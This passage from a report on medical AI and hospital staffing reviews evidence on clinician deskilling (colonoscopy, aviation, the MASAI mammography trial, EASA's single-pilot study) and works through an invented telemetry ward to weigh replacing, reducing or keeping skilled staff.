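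The loss at Montefiore came from a change in who is employed. The 12 nurses took whatever they knew about reviewing charts with them, and a refresher course for the remaining staff would not bring it back.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured the *adenoma detection rate*. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

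Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres installed colonoscopy software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

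| | Before installation | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. If the software caused this, experienced specialists got noticeably worse at unaided work within about three months.

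There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to examine people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Those extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The last column of the table fits that explanation, because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it. That difference could be due to chance, but a tool that helps doctors should have raised the share. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

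One centre also had an unusually large influence on the result. Its detection rate started at 39.7%, far above the others, and fell to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that very high figures tend to drop towards the average when measured again. Without that centre, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which chance could explain. Individual doctors' rates may also have dropped towards the average. The five women started at 37.5% and the 14 men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%.

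*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects other published objections. The study has no record of how long doctors spent looking, and critics find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with two secondary measures that didn't fall significantly. The second objection is weak for one of those measures, the number of adenomas found per examination. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a 20% drop that narrowly missed statistical significance and was almost exactly in proportion to the main result. The other measure is more reassuring, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. However, these are also rarer, so the study could have missed a moderate decline.

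If the effect is real, its speed suggests a change in habit more than a loss of skill, because someone with 27 years' experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and put it down partly to over-reliance, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was marking it, as if they were waiting for the marks. Such a habit also lets errors through, but it should be quicker to reverse than lost skill.

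Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this would be harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Such a shift is possible, but nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

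Replying to three letters, including one from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that the field needed rigorous trials to find out whether the effect was real. They also repeated that trials of colonoscopy AI compare examinations with and without it, often by the same doctors. If using the software makes doctors worse when it is off, the measured benefit will include making up for a decline the software caused. In Poland, comparing AI-on with AI-off days would have shown a gain of about three percentage points in the detection rate, although both figures were below the rate before installation. A hospital judging a pilot therefore needs a measurement from before the tool was installed.

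### Later studies of the same question

The best attempt to check the finding is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the hospital removed it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the original.

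| Share with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss as large as the 31% in Poland, but a smaller loss is still possible.

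Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might last only as long as people keep using the tool. That would be good news in the long run, but it wouldn't help a hospital that plans to keep using AI.

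The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence than it seems that experienced staff will keep their skills. The AI didn't improve those doctors' detection, so they may have paid it little attention, and people who never relied on a tool wouldn't lose skills by using it. A hospital that proposes to cut staff because of its AI presumably expects the remaining staff to rely on it.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, ran for three years and found that unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, called the study a reassuring signal. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that this could hide a loss of skill. Henry and East raised a different concern, that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without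 AI but only 0.7% of those with it. The researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, large enough for anyone to see without software, so the patients probably differed. They still say their study shows no evidence of deskilling, and that only large long-term studies can settle what AI does for patients.

One study found a sizeable fall and two didn't. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent, which is fair.

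Other specialties have even less evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish colonoscopy study. Warnings from other fields often rely on that same study, and citing it again doesn't strengthen the evidence. For instance, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* predicts that psychologists will lose diagnostic skill, but its main clinical evidence is the colonoscopy result.

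None of this research followed nurses or telemetry technicians, so a hospital would have to check for itself whether a nurse who has read AI summaries for three years can still find the important line in a full chart.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation has a longer record of people supervising automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying did worse on these thinking tasks.

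Manual skill can also fade, though. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), whom Budzyń and colleagues cite in their reply, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because a pilot who rarely flies by hand can still do it, but less accurately. The gaps in following the flight and spotting a failed instrument, by contrast, could leave the pilot unaware that anything is wrong.

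Catching an AI's errors is mostly this second kind of work. A nurse who has relied on summaries for years can probably still take a blood pressure well. But she may be slower to notice that a reading doesn't fit the patient's recovery, because she has stopped following that recovery herself. A hospital that tests only practical procedures could wrongly conclude that its staff still have the skills that oversight needs.

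The comparison probably makes hospitals look better than they are. Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks to keep flying, but few nurses ever have to show that they can work without the software.

### How routine cases prepare people for rare ones

A junior nurse who reads a thousand ordinary heart rhythms learns how much healthy people vary, and she notices a dangerous rhythm because it differs from the others. She also gets some of the thousand wrong, and a senior colleague corrects her. If software handles the ordinary rhythms and sends her only the difficult ones, she has less to compare them with and fewer chances to be corrected on harmless mistakes.

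El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, argue that trainee doctors who see fewer common illnesses may never develop the pattern recognition that experts rely on. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, summarises what is lost as repetition, correction and consolidation. Both papers are theoretical and contain no measurements. Software could also help trainees by showing them more rare cases than they would meet by chance.

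Studies of actual learners have had mixed results. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites two discouraging ones from outside medicine. Programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. School pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once they lost access, they scored below classmates who had never used it.

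Colonoscopy trainees have done better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI went on to have better quality measures than those who trained without it. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The inexperienced Norwegians didn't get worse either, but about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some harm. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

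The difference may come from what the AI leaves the learner to do. A trainee in colonoscopy still steers the camera, sees every stretch of bowel and gets an immediate hint about where to look, whereas the programmers could let the AI produce the answer. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. They note that calculators still leave the pupil to work out what to calculate. If this is right, an AI that marks a suspicious part of a heart trace threatens training less than one that writes the interpretation.

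An assessor can estimate the effect on training by counting cases. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection improved after they had done more than 140 supervised colonoscopies. Suppose a job offers 140 suitable cases a year and the AI does the work in four out of five. If a beginner learns little from the cases the AI handles, she needs about five years to get the practice that used to take one, and many people will have changed jobs by then.

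### Whether the AI removes the expert or the inexpert part

In *Expertise*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that when automation takes over some of an occupation's tasks, the effect on wages and employment depends on which tasks it takes. In four decades of US data, they found that when automation removed the tasks that needed less expertise, wages in the occupation rose and employment fell, because the remaining work was harder and fewer people could do it. When it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment grew, because less-trained people could do the job.

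An assessor can check whether a staffing plan fits the technology by looking at which tasks the AI takes over. If it does the filing and form-filling, the remaining work is harder on average, so hiring less-trained staff would be a mistake. If the AI interprets heart rhythms, less-trained staff may be able to do the remaining work, and the plan could work well on an ordinary day. But the hospital would then have few people who can tell when the interpretation is wrong, and staff wages would not reveal this shortage because the job no longer requires that skill.

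The same task can also be routine for one group and expert for another. Reading a rhythm strip is everyday work for a cardiologist but the most skilled part of a telemetry technician's job. Automating it frees the cardiologist for harder problems but may leave the technician with less skilled work, such as fetching supplies.

Autor and Thompson measured wages and jobs, not errors, and didn't study how people become experts. Beginners often learn the rest of a job by doing its simple parts, so an AI that takes over those parts can make a hospital need more experts while training fewer of them.

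### Why better AI can make skill harder to keep

Singh and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically. In their model, an employer decides over two periods how much of the work to route through a person and how much to leave to the AI.

In the model, the AI's *capability* is the share of tasks it completes correctly when it is working, and its *reliability* is how often it works. The worker's skill is the share of tasks she would complete correctly alone. This is assumed to be lower than the AI's capability, so involving her reduces output whenever the AI is working. When it isn't working, she does everything herself.

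Her skill then changes according to this equation:

**change in skill = (AI's capability − her skill) × reliability × [involvement × (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate) − erosion rate]**

Suppose an AI completes 90% of tasks correctly and a worker would complete 60% alone. If a fifth of the work goes through her, her skill falls to about 54% by the next period. This assumes the rates Singh and colleagues use in their illustrations (0.5 for learning and 0.3 for erosion).

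To find how much involvement would keep her skill steady, set the bracket to zero:

**involvement needed = erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate)**

| How often the AI fails | Share of the work she must be involved in to keep her skill |
|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

A more reliable AI gives a skilled worker fewer chances to practise alone, so she needs to be involved in more of the work done while the AI is running. But the employer has less reason to involve her, because it expects to need her less often and because involving her while the AI is working reduces output. Bainbridge identified this problem in the 1980s, and the model shows how the need to involve her can grow while the employer's incentive to do so shrinks. The model's percentages depend on invented rates, so they aren't suitable as staffing targets.

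A single employer whose workers can't leave will keep some skill as insurance against AI failures. It involves the least-skilled workers most, because they cost the least to train to a useful level, and it lets the best workers' skills decline towards that level. This choice depends only on how often the AI is expected to fail, not on how good it will be when it works.

When workers can move to another employer, their current employer may lose the skill it helped build, which discourages it from investing in them. But workers also prefer jobs that build skills, so an employer can attract them by leaving them more to do. The model assumes that employers can't offer higher pay instead, which is roughly true where hospitals follow fixed pay scales. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, employers invest less than a single employer would. If workers care a lot, employers may invest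 more, and they concentrate on the most skilled of the workers who fall short of the AI, because those workers value extra skill most. Beginners, who get the most attention when workers can't move, may then get the least.

A hospital may not be able to rely on the labour market to preserve its nurses' skills. Competition for good nurses might protect the skills of the strongest ones while leaving recent recruits to watch the AI work.

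The model leaves out much of what matters for oversight. In it, an AI failure is obvious, like a screen going blank, so the worker always knows when to take over and never has to catch a plausible wrong answer. Involving her while the AI is working always reduces output, which excludes the possibility of a checker who is weaker overall but sees errors the AI misses. Patient safety often depends on such checkers. In the invented ward described earlier, the staff caught 15 errors that the tool missed, even though the tool caught more errors overall.

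The model also weights every task equally, so a missed overdose counts no more than a misfiled form. It assumes that workers don't affect one another, which rules out seniors teaching juniors. It also assumes that keeping each worker is profitable and covers only how much to involve her, so it can't show what happens when an employer lays people off. Finally, it assumes that anyone at least as good as the AI never loses skill, which is odd because the paper cites experienced endoscopists as an example of decline. The model is best read as an argument that employers may let workers' skills decline even when they act sensibly by their own reckoning.

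### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most writers on deskilling recommend regular sessions without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly want practice free of all digital aids. Neither group tested this advice, though it sounds sensible.

The Polish study is some evidence against relying on scheduled practice without AI. The software was off on some dates, so the doctors did 47% of their diagnostic examinations without it after installation. Few hospitals would schedule nearly that much unaided practice. If the fall in detection was real, this practice didn't prevent it. Perhaps unaided work isn't enough unless someone also tells people what they missed. Longer breaks from the AI might help too, since the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss once it had gone completely.

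Unaided practice on real patients also puts them at risk. When the inexperienced Norwegians used AI, they found a growth of at least five millimetres in 7.6 more patients per 100. Switching the AI off to train them could mean that roughly one patient in 13 leaves with such a growth undetected. A hospital can reduce this risk by having a second person check the unaided work before the patient goes home, or by using old records for practice.

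Simulation avoids the risk to patients, and some evidence from aviation indirectly supports it. Casner's pilots could still fly by hand, perhaps partly because of regular simulator checks. Their difficulties suggest that hospital exercises should have nurses work out from the full chart what is happening to a patient, or notice that a monitor has stopped reporting, as well as practise responding to an announced emergency.

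Another option is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that such "cognitive-forcing" techniques might restore critical thinking, but they call for trials. The technique mainly targets automation bias on the case at hand, and it is unknown whether it preserves skill over years. Because every first answer is a record of unaided performance, the hospital can see a decline while it is happening, which sessions without AI don't allow. But the technique takes extra time and can't work where the AI responds instantly, as it does in colonoscopy. Staff who are short of time may also type anything to get to the AI's answer.

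For people still learning, the strongest evidence is for changing what the AI gives them. In the experiment with school pupils, Bastani and colleagues (2025) also tested a tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answer. Pupils who used it did better in practice and largely avoided the later drop. The experiment randomly assigned classes, which makes it better evidence than anything above, but its results for algebra may not carry over to hospital work. A chart tool could do something similar for new nurses by pointing to the relevant page and letting them write the summary.

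Some employers instead delay access to AI. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that first require a minimum number of cases without AI, and the oil company Shell, which has early-career staff frame a problem before using it. These rules guarantee some practice without AI. Some skills may not need such a delay, since the colonoscopy trainees who learned with AI from the start did well.

Rotation, in which staff regularly work in a job where they still do the task themselves, has the least direct evidence, though the short-haul pilots' better landings suggest that frequent real practice works. Rotation also requires that such a job still exist. A hospital could keep its nurses good at reading heart rhythms by giving each of them shifts at the telemetry station, but Springfield is phasing out the technicians who could have taught them there.

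## Decide whether to replace, reduce or keep the skilled staff

An assessor can use catch rates and skill tests to judge how well a team would perform after a change, but whether that performance is acceptable depends on the alternative. A monitoring system can help a ward where nobody watches the screens, but the same system can make a ward worse off if it replaces someone who watches them well.

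### Choose what to compare the proposal with

A hospital could compare its plan with its current staff, with the staff it would have after allowing for posts it can't fill, or with no service at all. A village clinic that has never had a doctor can fairly compare having a health worker who uses AI to having no care at all. A hospital that lays off staff who already do the work, as Montefiore did, has to compare its plan with keeping them.

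Managers who prefer to compare a plan with empty posts usually cite a national shortage of nurses. HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025), a US government forecast, projects that the country will have 8% fewer registered nurses than it needs in 2028 and 3% fewer in 2038. The *2026 Health Care Workforce Scan* (2025) from the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, also describes "persistent staffing shortages" and lists jobs that rely heavily on AI among the remedies.

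National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, says there is no shortage. Its *There is No Nurse Shortage* (2026) counts 4.91 million registered nurses with active licences in May 2025 and 3.76 million employed as registered nurses, which leaves 1.15 million who could in principle come back. In a survey of more than 4,000 nurses who had left hospital jobs, 65% said adequate staffing would make them more likely to return. Karen Lasater, whose research on skill mix supports the same conclusion, told Semuels (2026), in *Stop Saying There's a Nursing Shortage*, that the problem is less a lack of new nurses than "a leaking gas tank". Semuels estimates that well over two million licensed nurses are not working as nurses, but that includes practical nurses, so the union's figure is better for registered nurses.

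Both sets of numbers can be right. Some of the 1.15 million have surely retired or found work they prefer, and some who say they might return may not. But HRSA's forecast relies on the assumption that nurses will keep leaving at past rates. If they leave because wards are short of staff, as the union argues, employers could change those rates. The two sides mostly disagree about why posts are empty. A hospital that has made its own jobs unbearable shouldn't get an easier comparison as a result.

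National figures are a poor guide to any one hospital. HRSA expects a 24% nursing shortage outside metropolitan areas in 2028 and 5% inside them. By 2038 it expects California to be 22% short while Wyoming has 79% more registered nurses than it needs. The hospital's own vacancies are more useful. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Shortage factsheet* quotes a recruitment firm's survey which found that 8.6% of registered-nurse posts in acute hospitals across the country are empty, and that filling one with an experienced nurse takes 56 to 102 days on average. More than nine posts in ten are therefore filled, so a plan to remove a whole group of staff can't be judged as if all their posts were empty.

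The shortage is also a weak reason to replace registered nurses with practical nurses, because practical nurses are scarcer. HRSA expects the supply of practical nurses to meet 83% of demand in 2028 and 70% in 2038. Their numbers fell by 6.0% between 2020 and 2024, while the number of registered nurses grew by 9.4%, according to HRSA's *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025).

An assessor should accept vacancies as the comparison only for posts that are really empty and that the hospital has tried to fill at the going wage with a reasonable workload. That can be hard for a small employer. One told the University of Washington's *Washington’s Health Workforce Sentinel Network* (2026) that its salaries couldn't compete because of what it gets paid for care. If a hospital stops hiring a year before it proposes the change, the fair comparison is with staffing before the freeze. Whichever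 comparison applies, the assessor should also estimate what the present staff would achieve with the new tool.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could replace one of those readings for most women.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the images before switching on the software's marks. The same 16 radiologists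 worked on both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

The final results came out in January 2026 and include *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. These matter most for oversight because the readers missed some of them.

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
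| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. This is probably because the software marked suspicious areas for every reader and selected the women most likely to have cancer for a second reading.

The trial did not establish that interval cancers fell, although some of the publicity suggests they did. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) describes a 12% reduction, but *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives a range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial did show that interval cancers did not rise by as much as 20%, the limit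 the researchers had set in advance. At worst, the new arrangement might lead to about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

That is much better evidence for a staffing change than any of the tele-ICU trials, which did not test removing an expert. But a trained reader still examined every mammogram, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". A clinic with less experienced readers can't assume it would get the same result.

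Radiologists also spend time on the further tests that follow a recall, so 44% less reading does not mean that a hospital needs 44% fewer radiologists. The AI group had 1,110 recalls, compared with 1,027 in the other group. Gommers hopes that the time saved will go to other patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread beyond where they began, compared with 45 in the other group, and some of these might never have spread. The lowest-grade ones did not increase, which is reassuring. The researchers have not yet reported on cost-effectiveness or on later screening rounds, when the radiologists will have had less practice.

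Other trials have tested leaving some or all examinations to AI alone. In Spain, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested a plan in which no radiologist reads the examinations that software classes as low-risk. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women without putting anyone at extra risk. The plan cut radiologists' work by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled 15% more women and so failed the trial's test for recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI with no radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists (2% fewer, with a range from 7% fewer to 4% more).

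More recalls don't seem inevitable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. For this narrow task, replacing even the last human reader of a low-risk mammogram is now a serious option.

### One pilot at the controls

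Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed an EU-funded study by outside researchers of whether the change would be as safe. EASA concluded in 2025 that with today's cockpits an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

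Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, used a survey of pilots, earlier research and simulator experiments. They found five main problems:

- A pilot who falls ill may not notice or be able to call for help. In one simulation, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect the same range of problems.
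- Flying alone is tiring. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- The resting pilot may be slow to help, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants also found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions.
- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.
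- A pilot flying alone can't go to the toilet, and the proposed periods alone lasted up to two and a half hours.

These findings don't show that flying with one pilot would cause more accidents. The simulator studies were small. In one, crews handled an engine fire equally well after one pilot had been resting, although that pilot was already awake when the fire began. The manufacturers said that new aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, but gave too few details for anyone to judge those systems. An assessor who gets a similarly vague answer from a software vendor should, like the researchers, give the system no credit.

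Rutten and colleagues also applied a stricter test in aviation than the Swedish researchers did in the MASAI trial. They examined emergencies one at a time, and a single gap was enough to put equivalence in doubt. The Swedish researchers counted interval cancers across all women and tolerated an increase of up to 20%. If they had needed to prove equivalence for each type of cancer, they would probably have failed because they had too few cases.

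The difference is reasonable. Cancers are common enough to count in a trial, but airline crashes are so rare that nobody could run a trial of one-pilot flights large enough to show whether they crash more often. A radiologist also has time to look again, whereas a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what has happened and put on a mask if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet. Finally, Rutten and colleagues expected no real savings from one-pilot flights unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they saw no sign of that.

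Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA has moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030. In the meantime, it wants manufacturers to prove the new cockpit systems on flights with two pilots. Those flights would show whether the systems detect a sleepy pilot as quickly as a second pilot does, a comparison nobody can make once the second pilot has been removed.

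### A telemetry ward in numbers

A telemetry ward falls between these two cases. Dangerous heart rhythms are common enough to be counted, but they can kill within minutes. The following hospital and all its rates are invented.

The hospital has 200 dangerous events a year. Its alarms detect 95% of them, and nurses answer 70% of those alarms in time. Technicians get a response to 60% of the alarms that nurses don't answer in time, for example by phoning again or finding another nurse. They also catch half of the events that set off no alarm. The hospital plans to buy a better system and then do without technicians. The new system detects 98% of events and sends alarms to nurses' phones, so that they answer 80% in time.

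| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events the alarms detect | 190 | 196 |
| Answered in time by nurses | 133 | 157 |
| Answered late | 57 | 39 |
| Late responses that technicians recover | 34 | 0 |
| Events with no alarm | 10 | 4 |
| Events with no alarm that technicians spot | 5 | 0 |
| **Missed events** | **28** | **43** |

The alarms improve and so do the nurses, yet missed events rise by more than half. With no technicians, the basic formula for missed errors becomes:

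**missed events = events × (1 − share detected × share answered in time)**

To miss no more than 28, nurses would have to answer about 88% of alarms in time. If the hospital allowed itself a 20% increase in missed events, like the Swedish trial, they would still have to answer 85%. Here is what happens when other assumptions change:

| Arrangement | Missed events |
|---|---|
| New system, no technicians | 43 |
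| Same, but the alarms detect every event | 40 |
| Same as the plan, but nurses answer 90% in time | 24 |
| Same as the plan, but nurses still answer only 70% | 63 |
| New system and all the technicians | 18 |
| New system and half the technicians, who recover 40% of late responses and 25% of undetected events | 27 |
| Old system, no technicians | 67 |

Even a perfect detector wouldn't make the plan safe, because most of the missed events come from slow responses. So a drill that times how long nurses take to reach the bed is much more useful here than a vendor's accuracy figure.

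The assumption that nurses would answer more alarms without technicians is optimistic. In Baltimore, watchers dismissed 87% of alerts before they reached a nurse, so without them nurses would be interrupted much more often. Nurses may be losing other help too. Ariana Lucio, a nurse in El Paso, Texas, and a union member who has protested about staffing, told Semuels that her hospital had eliminated the clerk who answered her unit's phones and started assigning patients to the nurse in charge, who then had less time to help the others. Telemetry nurses are among those most likely to leave their jobs, according to *Nurse Turnover Is Rising Again*, so a response rate measured this year may depend on nurses who will soon leave.

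The technicians may recover fewer late responses than the example assumes. If they recover only a third, the hospital already misses about 43 events a year and the plan does no harm. Nobody has published the recovery rate for Springfield, so both the hospital and its critics are guessing.

Changing what the plan is compared with can also reverse the answer. If the technicians' station is empty 39% of the time because the hospital can't fill the posts, the hospital already misses 43 events a year, the same as under the plan. If the station is empty 8.6% of the time, like the average hospital nursing post, the hospital misses 31, and the plan is still worse. A hospital that has never had technicians misses 67, and the new system would prevent 24 of those misses.

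### What favours each choice

| | Replace | Reduce | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the staff catch | Little that the tool and remaining staff would miss | A lot, but mostly in cases the tool can pick out | A lot, across many different tasks |
| Evidence | Someone has tested the work without them | Someone has tested the work with fewer of them | Studies only added the tool |
| A missed error | Does little harm, or shows up in time to correct | Is serious, but slow to do harm | Can kill before anyone else notices |
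| Undoing the change | The hospital can soon rehire or retrain | Some of the experts are still there | The expertise takes years to rebuild |
| The savings | Prevent more harm elsewhere | Give experts time for other patients | Leave patient care |

Swedish screening fits the middle column almost completely, and one-pilot flight fits the last. Most proposals will fit more than one column, and for those the evidence and the severity of possible errors should count most. If an error can kill within minutes and nobody has tested the work without the staff who catch such errors, the hospital should keep them until somebody has done that test, even if the savings are large.

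Montefiore's decision looks easier to defend than Springfield's when judged by how much harm a mistake could do. If the hospital is right that the 12 nurses did paperwork, a mistake would usually lead to an insurance dispute, and there would be time to correct it. At Springfield, a missed heart rhythm could be fatal. But a telemetry technician needs much less training than a nurse with 20 years' experience, so Springfield could undo its decision sooner.

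*Severity* matters as well as the number of missed events. The invented plan leads to 15 more missed events a year. If one in ten is fatal, three more patients die every two years. If one in a hundred is fatal, one more patient dies about every six and a half years. A hospital should also check whether the new system misses different events from the old one, because six extra detections of a harmless rhythm don't make up for one late response to a cardiac arrest.

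*Cost* matters too, because keeping everyone isn't automatically the safest use of the money. Suppose the technicians cost $800 a day, as the watchers in Baltimore did, or $292,000 a year. If the hospital buys the new system anyway, keeping them prevents about 25 missed events a year (43 instead of 18), at roughly $11,000 each. If one missed event in ten is fatal, that is about $115,000 for each death prevented. The English staffing figures from Saville and colleagues imply about £24,000 for each death avoided by filling shortages of registered nurses. American wages are higher, and the English estimate assumes that staffing caused the difference in deaths, but the gap is wide enough that moving the money to short-staffed wards could save more lives. If half of the missed events were fatal, keeping the technicians would cost about $23,000 per death prevented, and it would be hard to find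 a use of the money that saved more lives.

The argument that savings will pay for better care can be sound only if the hospital says what it will buy. The technicians' wages would pay for about 20 hours of a registered nurse's time each day at $40 an hour, nearly enough for one extra nurse around the clock. If a drill shows that this nurse raises the share of alarms answered in time from 80% to 88%, the improvement offsets the extra missed events. If the savings go towards a deficit, patients get no benefit to offset those events. A hospital that would otherwise have to close the ward should compare the plan with closure.

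*Reversibility* matters because a hospital may not find out quickly that it was wrong to cut staff. Even if the invented hospital counted every event perfectly, it would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result in the first year. By then the technicians it let go would have other jobs. Keeping them for another year costs $292,000, and the hospital can still cut the posts later. When the evidence is poor, that is often worth the money, especially if the hospital spends the year running drills.

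A Swedish clinic that saw interval cancers rise could restore double reading, because it would still employ the radiologists who read the high-risk mammograms. Reducing skilled staff instead of removing them keeps this option open, although it becomes harder to use if the clinic cuts posts to match the lower workload.

Even a regulator can find it hard to go back to more staff. For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration let one pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, under an exemption that covered about 1,250 aircraft by the time it ended (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency withdrew the exemption in September 2026, citing safety and "widespread noncompliance" with its rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Within a month, the head of the agency was supporting a search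 for other ways to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Owners had presumably organised their flying around one pilot. Similarly, a hospital that has cut its technicians will have spent their wages on something else.

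## Set conditions and keep measuring after the change

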